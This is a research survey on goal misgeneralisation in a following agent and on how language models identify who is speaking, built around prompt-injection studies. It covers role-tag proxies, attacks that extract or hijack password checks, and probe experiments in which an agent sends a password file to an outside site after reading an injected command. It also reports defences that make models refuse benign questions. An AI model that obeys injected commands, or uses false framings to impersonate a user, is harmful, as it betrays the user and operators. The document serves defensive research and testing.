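*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes the learned goal as "follow the red agent". Red is the partner's colour in the videos, but the agent cannot see it. Its sensor returns the type and distance of each object it detects, and it returns colour only for spheres. An expert and an anti-expert therefore look identical to the agent until one leads it to a wrong sphere. A badge on the expert would help the agent tell them apart only if the sensor were changed to detect it.

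Bhoopchand and colleagues trained the agent only with scripted bots, but it also followed recordings of a human player, scoring 0.85 on the measure above in obstacle-free worlds with four spheres. So it was not relying on the bot's particular way of moving, though all the recordings came from one member of the research team. In another test, the expert ran the loop in one of two equally good directions. Over 1,000 trials, every loop the agent completed went the same way as the expert's, so the agent was copying the route and not just starting to move because the expert was there.

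Bhoopchand and colleagues found individual units in the agent's network whose activity indicated whether the expert was present. They call these units social neurons and attribute them partly to the auxiliary loss. Such a unit need not distinguish a good guide from a bad one, since the agent never encountered a bad one in training.

The effect of proximity remains untested because a single partner is always the nearest. There is reason to expect a problem, though, because the auxiliary loss targets the nearest player's position. With two partners, it would train the network to track whoever was closer, regardless of which one knew the order. A developer who wanted the agent to choose between partners would need to change that target first.

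### Why a random partner is an easier test

Bhoopchand and colleagues also made the expert's movements noisy. The agent could still learn and remember the route until the noise exceeded 30 per cent, and could follow successfully even at 50 per cent, although it had never met a noisy expert in training. But a noisy expert still heads for the right spheres, so following it still earns reward. The experiment therefore measures how well the agent tolerates a poor demonstration and doesn't show whether it would stop following a misleading expert.

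A partner that moves at random is also a weak test. It rarely enters a sphere, so following it does little harm. It also doesn't move purposefully, so an agent that had learned to follow anyone who does could ignore it and pass. Placing random wanderers beside real experts has the same weakness. The anti-expert moves as skilfully as the expert and differs only in where it goes, so an agent that judges partners by skill alone will fail.

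Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained learners that were more selective. Their game, on which Bhoopchand and colleagues modelled theirs, uses a 13-by-13 grid. The goals look identical, and an agent loses 1.5 points for reaching one out of order. The experts aren't told the order and must find it by trial and error. The learners wait until an expert has found it and then follow, so the expert loses the points for wrong guesses. Agents that trained alone stopped after the first goal and never scored more than 1. Most of the learners that trained with experts and had an extra prediction target ended up scoring more than the experts.

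Each player's colour helped the learners judge whom to follow. It changed from red towards blue as the player collected rewards and went back to red when the player incurred a penalty. The game computed the colour from the player's actual rewards, so players could not fake it. All players also shared one reward function, so a successful player's route was worth copying. Ndousse and colleagues leave experts with different goals to future work. A blue player that was successfully pursuing a different goal could mislead a learner as badly as an anti-expert, and a learner that trusted blue would be more likely to follow it.

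### The proposed remedy

Bhoopchand and colleagues call their agent's failure unsurprising, because it had trained only with near-perfect experts. They suggest training it with more varied partners, including noisy experts and experts whose objectives differ from the agent's. They expect the agent would then learn which partners to follow and when to explore alone. Shah and colleagues repeat the suggestion but warn that developers would struggle to anticipate every relevant kind of variation. No published study seems to have retrained this agent with such partners and repeated the anti-expert test.

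The reward for learning to be selective about which partners to follow may also be small. In the ten-sphere example, an agent that reasons perfectly beats a blind follower by 12 points when the partner is an anti-expert, and the two score the same when the partner is an expert. If 1 per cent of training partners are anti-experts, being selective adds only 0.12 points to an average of about 9.8.

Noisy experts make the decision harder because a penalty may come from a genuine expert's mistake. Suppose 1 per cent of partners are anti-experts, which are always wrong after the first sphere, and the rest are genuine experts that are wrong at one sphere in ten. The odds that a partner is genuine start at 99 to 1, and each consecutive penalty divides them by ten. They fall to about 10 to 1 after one penalty, roughly even after two, and 10 to 1 against after three. An agent trained with noisy experts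 and anti-experts would have to learn to wait for a second or third penalty before giving up on a partner, whereas one trained with perfect experts and anti-experts could leave after the first.

### How people choose whom to copy

People can make a similar choice from indirect evidence. In *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023) recruited 150 adults in the UK to play a grid game, collecting coloured gems for points. Each player received one of two sets of gem values. Players first watched two simulated agents, one with the player's values and one with the other set. Each agent always took the best route for its own values.

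Next, 72 of the players could no longer see where the gems were, only which way each agent had gone. In both of these levels, 63 of them took a path closer to that of the agent who shared their values. When the 72 players faced new gems of unknown value, 50 stayed with the same agent in one level and 55 in the next.

The other 78 players had the harder task of inferring which of two unfamiliar agents shared their values. They watched these agents choose among new gems, alongside the original two. In the first test level, 52 players followed the right newcomer. In the second, only 41 did, which is close to chance. Taylor-Davies and colleagues suggest that by then some players were curious about the gem they had not yet tried.

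Players saw two equally skilled agents with different goals, the comparison missing from Ndousse and colleagues' game. But the evidence is hard to interpret. Fifty-three of the 150 players mentioned choosing at random when they explained their decisions. Others may have believed that both agents wanted the same gems and that one was better at getting them, although the instructions ruled this out.

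People also use proxies. Taylor-Davies and colleagues cite a study in which children preferred to copy adults over other children, even when those children knew more about the task. They also cite an experiment in which people received advice from someone with a motive either to help or to mislead them, and followed it to the extent that they believed the adviser wanted to help.

Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues had 3,450 people in 20 populations pass methods for sorting an unknown sequence of numbers down through 12 generations. Complex methods survived when people could choose whom to learn from, but often died out when people had no choice.

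### A guide is not a principal

In all of these experiments, the learner was looking for a good source of information. Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent earned points for its own visits to spheres, not for helping its partner, so the anti-expert was a bad guide rather than a false principal. In the formula at the start, the agent had no opportunity to get the first probability wrong, but it got the second wrong by treating the partner's route as reliable evidence about a goal that the reward had already fixed.

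The test also does not show that the agent would adopt a stranger's goal, because an agent can follow a partner without serving it. The anti-expert gained nothing from being followed. If its goal had required someone else to open a gate, an agent that had learned only to follow would have walked to the gate with it and left the gate shut.

This result bears on the hope that feedback within an episode will correct a wrong first guess. The agent had better feedback than most assistants could expect. Every wrong sphere produced an immediate penalty that depended on the correct goal, and the anti-expert could not tamper with it. The agent received these penalties as inputs but had not learned to act on them, because following its partner had never gone wrong in training. An assistant that learns about its principal's wishes only through people's words and actions would have weaker feedback.

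### Making the partner's goal the target

A tester could adapt this to test principal identification by using two partners who each want the agent to follow a different loop. Both partners show their loops and then leave. A badge that the agent's sensor can read marks one partner as the principal, and the agent earns points for visiting the spheres in that partner's order. During training, the tester should draw the two loops independently and pick the principal at random.

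To test whether agents use proximity to identify the principal, the tester would train one group with the principal always nearer and another with random distances. The auxiliary loss should cover both partners' positions in both groups, since otherwise the loss itself may favour the nearer partner. In the test, the principal keeps the badge but the other partner stands nearer. If the first group runs the nearer partner's loop and the second runs the principal's, the first group has learned proximity as a proxy. Moving the badge to the other partner, with everything else unchanged, should then change the second group's behaviour but not the first's.

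Five spheres are convenient because the loops A, B, C, D, E and A, C, E, B, D share no steps and together include every possible step. Each move after the first therefore fits exactly one partner's loop. An agent that has chosen a partner will make nearly all its moves on one loop, while an agent that is lost will divide its moves about evenly between the two. The tester should also run episodes with the principal alone to check that the agent can learn and repeat a loop.

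The agent should not see its reward during the main test, since it could otherwise find the right loop by trial and error without identifying anyone. A second run with the reward visible would show whether the agent can recover from choosing the wrong partner.

Even in this design, the agent serves its principal by copying a route. In a stricter version, the partners would stay and run their own loops through gates that only the agent can open, much as Keurulainen and colleagues' helper could open a gap in a wall. The agent would have time to open gates for only one partner, so it would have to choose whom to help, and following either of them would bring no reward.

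## Testing whether a language model goes by task type or position

Cue-conflict tests are easier to run on language models than on simulated agents because the tester only has to move text around in a prompt. The role tag is the sign of authority that the model can read, and the tester checks whether the model relies on it or on something that usually accompanies it. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran a series of such tests and found that models used two proxies for the role tag, the type of task a text describes and how close the text is to the start of the prompt.

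### Why resisting known attacks proves little

Developers usually test role separation with attacks, in which the user message contains an instruction that contradicts the system message. The model passes if it follows the system message. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can pass because it registers that the text came from the user and gives it less weight, or because it has learned to refuse whenever it sees wording typical of attacks. Attack wording appears only in the user role in both the training data and the tests, so the two rules produce the same answers. As a result, attack wording would never indicate the wrong role in a cue audit.

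To distinguish the two rules, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3.5 using data modelled on the instruction-hierarchy training that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. They then wrote 50 test prompts in ten fields, such as finance and law. Each system message named a kind of request to refuse, and each user message made such a request. They also added a sentence telling the model to drop its restrictions, placing it either in the user message or at the end of the system message. A user has no authority to lift the restriction, but whoever writes the system message does, so the model should refuse in the first case and comply in the second.

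The fine-tuned model refused 99.8 per cent of the time when the sentence came from the user and 99.2 per cent when it came from the system. The original model refused 100 per cent of the time for the user and 74 per cent for the system. Each figure covers 500 responses, ten per prompt, so the gap between user and system is 3 responses for the fine-tuned model and 130 for the original. A conventional attack test would have measured only the user figures, which are nearly perfect for both models. It would not have shown that fine-tuning removed most of the model's sensitivity to who was speaking.

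A system message that sets a restriction and then cancels it is odd, and a cautious model might reasonably keep to the restriction. The fine-tuned model was also a reconstruction, not a model OpenAI trained for release. Still, the result shows that a model can reach a near-perfect score on attacks while almost entirely ignoring roles.

Rules of this kind also do harm when there is no attack. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave prompts containing two unrelated exam questions to models trained with StruQ or SecAlign, two published fine-tuning defences. On a set of general-knowledge questions, a Llama 3 model with StruQ refused 6 per cent of first questions and 90 per cent of second questions, compared with 0.5 and 4 per cent without StruQ. The defence also cut the model's accuracy on second questions from 62 to 5 per cent. Li and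 colleagues attribute this to the defences' training data, in which attacks tend to come late in the prompt. They also found that inserting a single word common in attacks could raise false refusals by up to 50 per cent.

### Training without attacks

Wang and colleagues used attacks only for evaluation, not training, so that a model could not succeed by memorising what attacks look like.

Wang and colleagues also simplified the roles so that the system message contains only instructions and the user message contains only data for them. If the user message contains something that looks like a command, the model should translate, summarise or classify it but never carry it out. In ordinary chat, users may give instructions as long as these don't contradict the system message. They left that setting out because a failure there could mean either that the model confused the roles or that it didn't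 notice the contradiction.

The training set had about 2,300 examples built around 50 system instructions, such as summarising or translating a text. GPT-4 wrote user texts that a reader could take as either data or a request. In one example, the system instruction is to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user text is a question about what would happen if humans could live forever. The right response is "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the question.

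In the evaluation, the system message set up a password check, and the user message contained an attack meant to get around it. The attacks came from Gandalf and Tensor Trust, two online games in which players try to trick a language model. Some attacks were meant to extract the system message, and others to hijack the check so that the model would grant access without the password. The score is the share of attacks that the model handled correctly. Wang and colleagues used 114 prompts from one Gandalf set and 500 from each of the other three sets.

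They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and later repeated the work on Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9b-it. After training, Llama's score rose from 10 to 90 per cent on one Gandalf set and from 0 to 86 per cent on the other.

### Swapping the system and user text

Wang and colleagues read through the attacks that still worked and found some surprisingly simple ones. In one, the user asked the model to check the grammar of the phrase that grants access, and the model printed the phrase in doing so. The training data included grammar checking tasks, with the instructions coming from the system. The model may have obeyed the user's request because system messages usually contained that type of task.

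To test this, Wang and colleagues took examples held back from training and swapped the contents of the two messages, leaving the role tags in place. In the example above, the question about living forever would become the system's instruction, and the request to classify it would become the user's data. A model that relied on the tags should answer differently after the swap. The outputs stayed largely the same, so the model was using task type as a proxy for role. Wang and colleagues give no figure for "largely", so this result is hard to compare with a repeat of the test on another model.

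They then added swapped examples to the training data, with target answers that ignored the user text. The table gives Llama's scores before fine-tuning, after training on the first data set, and after training with the swapped examples included.

| Attack set | Original model | First data set | With swapped examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 10% | 90% | 94% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% |
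| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% |

The Gandalf scores had little room to improve, but the extraction score nearly tripled and the hijacking score more than doubled. Some of these gains could come from more training data, since Wang and colleagues report no run with the same number of extra unswapped examples. With the swapped examples, more than a quarter of the hijacking attempts still succeeded.

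### Moving the key instruction away from the start

Swapping the messages' contents still leaves the system message first in every example, so a model can get a perfect score by following whatever text comes first, without using the tags.

Real system messages often open with general remarks, such as a sentence telling the model that it is an AI assistant. Wang and colleagues added such remarks either before or after the key instruction, which defines the task. All the additions were in the system message, so a model that relied on the tags should have performed equally well in both cases. On the Gandalf summarization attacks, remarks before the key instruction hurt performance far more than remarks after it.

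A narrower attack allowed more precise measurement. The system message asked for a yes or no answer on whether the user text contained a password, and the user text tried to make the model begin its reply with a different word. The tester could then compare the model's scores for the three possible first words instead of judging whole replies. With nothing inserted, the model's accuracy was 100 per cent. Inserting the first general sentences before the key instruction cut accuracy to below 50 per cent, and further sentences lowered it gradually.

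General sentences still have meaning, though, and the model might have mistaken one of them for its task. Wang and colleagues therefore ran two tests that added no meaningful text. In one, they put "empty" tokens, such as line breaks, before the key instruction. In the other, they left the text alone and changed only its position numbers, which give each token's place in the prompt. Software normally counts up from 0, but a tester can assign other numbers, so that the key instruction is numbered as if it came hundreds of tokens later. In both tests, the model gradually stopped treating the system text as an instruction as the distance from the start grew.

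The position-number test is more precise than the empty-token test because it keeps every word and tag the same. But training included no jumps in the numbering, so the jump itself might have affected the model's behavior. Adding empty tokens avoids the jump, although a long run of them is also unusual. Because the results of the two tests agree, distance from the start is the most likely explanation.

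Wang and colleagues suggest that the model gave special weight to the text nearest the start and treated everything after it equally. When a general remark came first, the key instruction would have had no more weight than the attacker's text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports a matching result from measurements inside a model, where later tokens of a long system message register less clearly as system text.

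### Why the tags may be a weak signal

In the first data set, the role tag, the order of the messages, the distance from the start and the type of task all identified the system text, so training did little to favor the tag over the other cues.

Wang and colleagues hypothesize that tags are hard for a model to pick up and the start of the text is easy. A tag is only a few tokens long, and text in this format is rare in the data a model learns from before it is trained as an assistant. Earlier researchers found that language models direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens, whatever these are, a pattern they call an attention sink. A model that already singles out the first tokens can easily learn to treat them as the ones to obey.

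One experiment supports the first half of the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues let training adjust the model's internal representation of the tags, which should have let the tags become more distinctive. Llama's extraction score rose only from 33 to 35 per cent, and its hijacking score fell from 33 to 32 per cent. But the experiment tested only one way of strengthening the tags, and Wang and colleagues offer the explanation as a guess.

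They also treat message order, along with the tags, as a reliable signal of role. Order is reliable in their data but not in every application. Some chat formats accept a system message late in the conversation, and a model that had learned to rely on order would rank that message below the user's text.

### Position-enhanced fine-tuning

If a model readily learns from position, a developer can make position carry the role. Wang and colleagues call their method position-enhanced fine-tuning. It leaves a gap of $d$ between the position numbers of the system text and those of the user text. If the last system token has number $k$, then

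$$\text{number of the first user token} = k + 1 + d$$

Suppose the system message has 40 tokens and the user message has 20. The system tokens are numbered 0 to 39, and the user tokens would normally be numbered 40 to 59. With a gap of 512, the user tokens are numbered 552 to 571 instead. Neighbouring tokens within each message are still one apart, so the model can follow the word order, but the last system token and the first user token are now 513 apart instead of 1.

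Without the gap, number 45 belongs to the user in this prompt but to the system in a prompt with a longer system message. The gap keeps system and user numbers from overlapping as long as every system message has 512 tokens or fewer. The software assigns the numbers by role, so a user cannot change them by writing differently.

Wang and colleagues tried gaps from 64 to 1,024 and kept the one that did best on held-out examples, 512 for Llama and 256 for Gemma. The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with the new method, both using the first data set, without the swapped examples.

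| Attack set | Llama, ordinary | Llama, with gap | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, with gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarization | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap clearly helped against extraction in both models. Its effect on hijacking in Llama was small enough to be chance, and half of the hijacking attempts on Gemma still succeeded. Llama's score on the summarization attacks fell by five points, but that is only about six of the set's 114 prompts and could also be chance.

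The swapped examples helped Llama much more than the gap did, raising extraction to 96 per cent and hijacking to 72 per cent. When a developer knows the proxy, adding examples that contradict it seems to be the better repair. Wang and colleagues argue for the gap on the grounds that developers will not find every proxy and that patching the data for each one never ends.

Their results only partly support this argument. When they combined the gap with the swapped examples and repeated the tests with inserted sentences, the gap did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all four attack sets in both models. It also did better than adding training examples with general sentences already inserted. But they had found both proxies before they tested the gap, and one of them was position, which the gap changes directly. It is still unknown whether the gap helps against a proxy nobody has identified.

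The gap could create a new proxy. If a model learns that high position numbers indicate user text, it may treat the end of a very long system message as user text. A developer can check for this with system messages longer than the gap.

On ordinary password entries, Llama was right 98 per cent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 97 per cent with a gap of 256 and 96 per cent with a gap of 512. Gemma was always right. The method therefore reduces accuracy only slightly compared with ordinary fine-tuning, although this comparison doesn't measure any accuracy lost through ordinary fine-tuning. The developer has to control how the model assigns position numbers to its input, which customers of a hosted model generally can't do. Changing position numbers is only one way of marking the source of each token.

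### Do larger models use the roles?

Wang and colleagues' main tests covered two small models that they had trained themselves. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models as their developers had released them, from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to GPT-4o. The system message set one formatting rule and the user message set a conflicting one, such as all capitals in one and all lowercase in the other. The test combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of rules and put each rule in the system message half the time, which made 1,200 prompts.

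Given a single rule, the models followed it 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When the rules conflicted, they followed the system's rule far less often, with averages ranging from 9.6 per cent of replies for Qwen to 45.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini. Larger models did not always do better, as GPT-4o averaged 40.8 per cent, less than the smaller GPT-4o mini.

Geng and colleagues also put both rules in the user message, numbered them, and stated that the first took priority. Llama-3.1-70B then followed the right rule 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 14.2 per cent when only the roles indicated priority. The models' failure to prioritise rules by role was therefore not simply an inability to rank two rules.

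In some of the conflicts, the content of the rules affected which one the models followed. With both rules in the user message, all six models tended to follow the rule for lowercase over the rule for capitals, and the rule for at least ten sentences over the rule for fewer than five. A tester who always puts the lowercase rule in the system message would mistake this tendency for obedience to the system message, so each rule has to be tested in both roles.

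In the final version of *Control Illusion* (2026), Geng and colleagues compared roles with social labels. They put both rules in one user message and attributed them to, say, a CEO and an intern, or to a majority and a minority of experts. Counting only replies that satisfied exactly one rule, they measured how often the higher-ranking source won:

| Model | System over user | CEO over intern | Majority over minority |
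|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues take this as evidence that labels outweigh roles, but the scores need to be compared with chance. The test balanced the order of the rules and which label each one carried, so a model that ignored the labels should score about 50 per cent. Against that baseline, the majority label worked on all three models, but the CEO label had little effect on Qwen and none in the intended direction on Claude.

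By the same standard, Qwen's 14.4 per cent in the first column shows a strong preference for the user's rule, not indifference to the roles. But that rule also came later in the prompt, next to the task, so the test cannot show whether Qwen favoured it because it came from the user or because of its position.

### Separating the role from the position

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, controlled for the order of the rules. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules. For each pair, they measured how often the models followed the rule in the system message, then put both rules into a single user message and measured how often the models followed the first one. Subtracting the second figure from the first shows how much the system message adds beyond the effect of coming first.

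A rule did better in the system message than at the front of a user message by 45 percentage points for Gemma-4-31B and by 20 points for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It did worse in the system message by 29 and 26 points for two Llama models and by 15 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Across three sizes of Gemma 4, the difference was −3 points for the smallest and +19 and +45 for the larger two, which suggests that the effect grows with size in that family.

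The control changes two things, though, because it moves a rule out of the system role and merges two messages into one. Laddha and colleagues found that merging matters by itself. They tested two conflicting lines, neither of them from the system. Depending on the model, the first line was followed 72 to 95 per cent of the time when both lines were in one message, but only 23 to 63 per cent when they were in separate messages. Some of the apparent harm from the system role in Llama and Qwen may therefore come from splitting the text. For gpt-oss-20b, splitting lowered the first line's share from 76 to 53 per cent, so the 20-point gain probably understates what the system role contributes.

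A cleaner comparison keeps the text and its position the same and changes only the role. Laddha and colleagues did this with a developer's policy, which they sent either under its real role or as a user message labelled with its source. When the policy came last, the two gpt-oss models followed it about 88 per cent of the time under the developer role and 54 to 63 per cent as a labelled user message, so these models respond to the role. When the policy came first, the result depended on the task. In tool and file-writing tasks, every model followed the policy less often under its real role, by 6 to 49 percentage points, possibly because the role also placed it beside the tool descriptions.

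Laddha and colleagues' models had up to 122 billion parameters, so sensitivity to position is not confined to small models. But the position they favour varies. When the conflicting lines were in the same message, all 14 models favoured the first, which resembles Wang and colleagues' finding. When they were in different messages, the Qwen 3 models usually followed the later one, and a policy at the start of the system message prevailed in only 6 to 17 per cent of its conflicts. Wang and colleagues' models had learned from data in which the system text always came first and user text was never an instruction. The same test can give the opposite result after different training, so a tester should try each text both early and late.

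No 2026 study seems to have repeated the empty-token or position-number tests on larger models, so the evidence that distance from the start can itself act as a proxy for role still comes mainly from one 8-billion-parameter model.

### Adapting the tests to an agent

Wang and colleagues' data set is also narrow, with 50 instructions, one password-checking scenario and two roles. Training on a few kinds of conflict may not carry over to others. Geng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four of their six kinds of formatting conflict, and the gains on the other two were inconsistent.

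An agent that reads email or web pages needs at least a third role, for tool output, and its user's text is often a legitimate instruction. To extend the tests to such agents, a tester could write pairs of harmless, incompatible requests and put one in the user message and the other in a tool result. The tester would then independently vary which request has the user role, which comes first, and which resembles the tasks in the training data, giving eight versions of each pair.

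An agent that relies on the role should follow the user's request in all eight versions. If it follows the earlier request regardless of who made it, it is relying on position, and if it follows the familiar kind of request, it is relying on task type. With 500 replies per version, a difference of more than about six percentage points between two versions is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester should also run each request alone, since an agent that cannot carry out a request will appear to reject it.

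Some chat formats don't allow every version. A tool result normally follows a user message, so putting it first may require adding an earlier exchange to the conversation. The other versions then need the same exchange, or they will differ in how far the messages are from the start as well as in their order.

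## Measuring who a language model takes to be speaking

An agent that carries out a command hidden in a web page has followed an injected instruction. Cue-conflict tests can measure how often this happens and identify which wordings or positions make it more likely, but they cannot determine whether the agent mistook the command for its user's or registered that it came from a web page and obeyed anyway.

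An agent fails at principal identification only if it misidentifies the source of a command. Marking sources more clearly could help such an agent, but would do little for one that identifies the source correctly and obeys anyway. Wang and colleagues' swap test does not distinguish these cases, because a model whose output stays the same when two messages are swapped may have failed to detect the swap, or may have detected it and given it no weight.

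Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* that in a prompt injection, the model mistakes the source of the text. The essay is a plain-language companion to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. Their evidence comes from measurements inside models.

### How a role probe works

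A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a hidden state, a long list of numbers that reflects the token and the text before it. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from hidden states. Ye and colleagues trained probes to predict which role tag surrounds a token.

1. For each model, they took 250 passages of ordinary web text that contained no instructions.
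2. They wrapped a copy of every passage in each of five role tags: system, user, assistant, tool, and the tag that marks a model's private reasoning.
3. They ran the 1,250 copies through the model and recorded the hidden states of the passages, leaving out the tags themselves.
4. They trained a classifier at each layer to predict the tag from the hidden state.
5. They applied the classifier to new text without further training and averaged its output over the tokens of interest.

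The classifier is linear, which means that it multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. For a token with hidden state $h_t$, the probability of role $r$ is

$$P(r \mid h_t) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h_t + b_r}}{\sum_s e^{w_s \cdot h_t + b_s}}$$

Training sets the weights $w_r$ and the constant $b_r$ for each role, and the sum runs over all the roles. A token's "userness" is its probability for the user role, and its "toolness" and "systemness" are its probabilities for the tool and system roles.

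In real conversations, text under user tags also reads like a user's requests, so a probe trained on them could identify the tag from the style. It would then have the same fault it is supposed to detect in the model. Putting every passage under all five tags prevents this, because a rule based on content is then right one time in five, no better than guessing. Ye and colleagues also added filler text so that position would not reveal the role.

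Other researchers have seen probes fail this way. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) warns that a probe learns whatever separates its training examples, even if it isn't the property of interest. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a probe meant to detect whom a prompt named as the source of an order. The probe learned the wording instead, and when the wording changed, it did about as well as guessing, or worse.

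Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it was accurate on neutral passages held back from training and could identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations, which it had never encountered.

### When style and tag disagree

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes between a user and gpt-oss-20b, including the model's private reasoning. The researchers scored it with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything under a single user tag. Each row below gives the average score for the text's original role.

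| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | All under a user tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The reasoning text had a userness of only 2 per cent under the user tag. Although the probe was trained only on the effects of tags, it gave almost the same scores to text without them. Writing style must therefore shift the hidden states in much the same direction as a tag does.

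Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations based on real user messages, because one conversation is weak evidence. They had each model write its own replies, then wrapped whole conversations in tool tags. The wrapped user messages resemble injected instructions, which read like a user's requests but arrive in tool results. The table gives the scores for the user-written text.

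| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Style clearly affected userness more than the tag did in all four models. If the tags had determined userness, it would have been close to zero under tool tags.

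The tag did have some effect, though, and percentages near 100 hide how much. For gpt-oss-20b, userness of 99.7 per cent means odds of about 332 to 1, and 87.6 per cent means about 7 to 1, so the tool tag cut the odds by a factor of nearly 50. In the other three models it cut them by a factor of two or less. (These figures are rough, because the percentages are averages over many tokens.)

The model may also be interpreting the text correctly. A tool result that contains an entire conversation looks like a transcript, and a model can correctly represent part of a transcript as a user's words. It would be mistaken only if it treated those words as coming from its own user now. The probe cannot distinguish these cases, because all the user-tagged text in its training data came from the current user.

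*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* concludes that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the hidden states), which is too strong because a tag could leave a second trace in a direction that this probe ignores. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* reports that probes on four open-weight models identified the marker of a text's source with 97.5 to 100 per cent accuracy. Those models therefore contained information about the source, but this doesn't establish that they used it when deciding what to do.

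### Claimed identity and position

Users write in too many ways for researchers to add or remove "user style" cleanly, so Ye and colleagues varied userness by keeping one command fixed and writing 212 framings to surround it. Some explicitly labeled the text as coming from the user, a tool or the assistant. Others imitated the role markers of other companies' models, and 30 gave no hint of a role.

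They then measured the userness of only the command, not the framing or the rest of the page. Framings that named the user made up 24 per cent of the total but all of the top 5 per cent by userness. A false statement about who was speaking was enough to change the model's internal estimate of the source of the identical words that followed.

Position had a similar effect on systemness. The researchers removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message 100 tokens from the start. The message's systemness was about 5 per cent, while that of untagged text at the beginning approached 100 per cent. This result agrees with the behavioural evidence that models treat closeness to the start as a sign of system text, but it comes only from gpt-oss-20b.

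The scores also helped predict which of two conflicting instructions the model would follow. On 160 prompts adapted from Geng and colleagues' tests, the ratio of systemness to userness gave an AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for prompt length. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case in which the model followed the user's instruction ranks above one in which it did not, so guessing would give 0.5.

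### From userness to obedience

To find out whether userness predicts obedience, the researchers gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b the harmless task of summarising a Wikipedia article. The page also contained the fixed command, which told the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside site. They ran 1,000 trials with randomly chosen framings and pages. The agent obeyed the command in 2 per cent of trials in the lowest band of userness and 70 per cent in the highest, and the rate rose almost steadily between them.

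In a regression that controlled for the role named in the framing, each rise of 10 percentage points in userness multiplied the odds of obedience by about 1.8. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that framings which name the user are more persuasive and happen to have higher userness. But at equal userness, naming the user still multiplied the odds by about 2.3 compared with naming the assistant. If a false claim worked only by raising userness, this factor should be close to 1. Either the probe measures the model's estimate imperfectly, or the claim also affects obedience in some other way.

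Because the framings were random and the command never changed, the experiment shows that framing affects obedience. However, the researchers did not set userness directly, and a framing that raises it might also make the command easier to notice on a crowded page or look less like an attack. Another useful measurement would be how often the same agent sends the file when its real user asks. If that rate were 70 per cent, the agent would be obeying the most user-like injections as often as it obeys its user.

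In a separate demonstration, the same researchers got leading models from late 2025 to accept forged reasoning as their own. Ye and colleagues write that closed models now mostly resist this.

The choice of model may have favoured the theory. A linear probe could distinguish user text from assistant text in every model the researchers tried, but it could distinguish reasoning in fewer of them, and it worked unusually well for all five roles in gpt-oss-20b. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently.

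Gupta and Tembey (2026), who work at a security company, provide a partial outside check in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They adapted the role probes to two other open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, and measured how well the systemness of an outside text separated prompts containing an injection from harmless ones. For injections that the model obeyed, the AUC was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma. For injections that it resisted, the AUC was 0.63 on Qwen and 0.76 on Gemma.

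These results fit the theory, with two reservations. First, the successful and failed attacks differed in wording, so systemness may not explain why some succeeded. Some successful attacks also had an added sentence presenting the command as authoritative, which could raise systemness by itself. Second, a measure of how far the model's attention had shifted away from the user's task identified successful attacks better on both models, at 0.95 and 0.89.

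### Editing the hidden states

A direct causal test would keep the text fixed and change only the model's internal estimate of the text's source. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Readable Before Actionable*. They gave models prompts in which the user asked them either to carry out a command or to summarize a note containing the same command. They then took the average difference between the two sets of hidden states as a direction from "data" to "instruction".

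A probe could tell the two cases apart even when quotation marks were misleading (AUC 0.92 for both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). Yu and colleagues then pushed the hidden states towards "data" while agents did simulated office tasks that contained injected instructions. On tasks set in a copy of the Slack chat service, the attacks' success rate against Qwen stayed close to its usual 34.6 per cent. Against Llama, it fell from 32.5 to 31.6 per cent, about the same as after a random edit.

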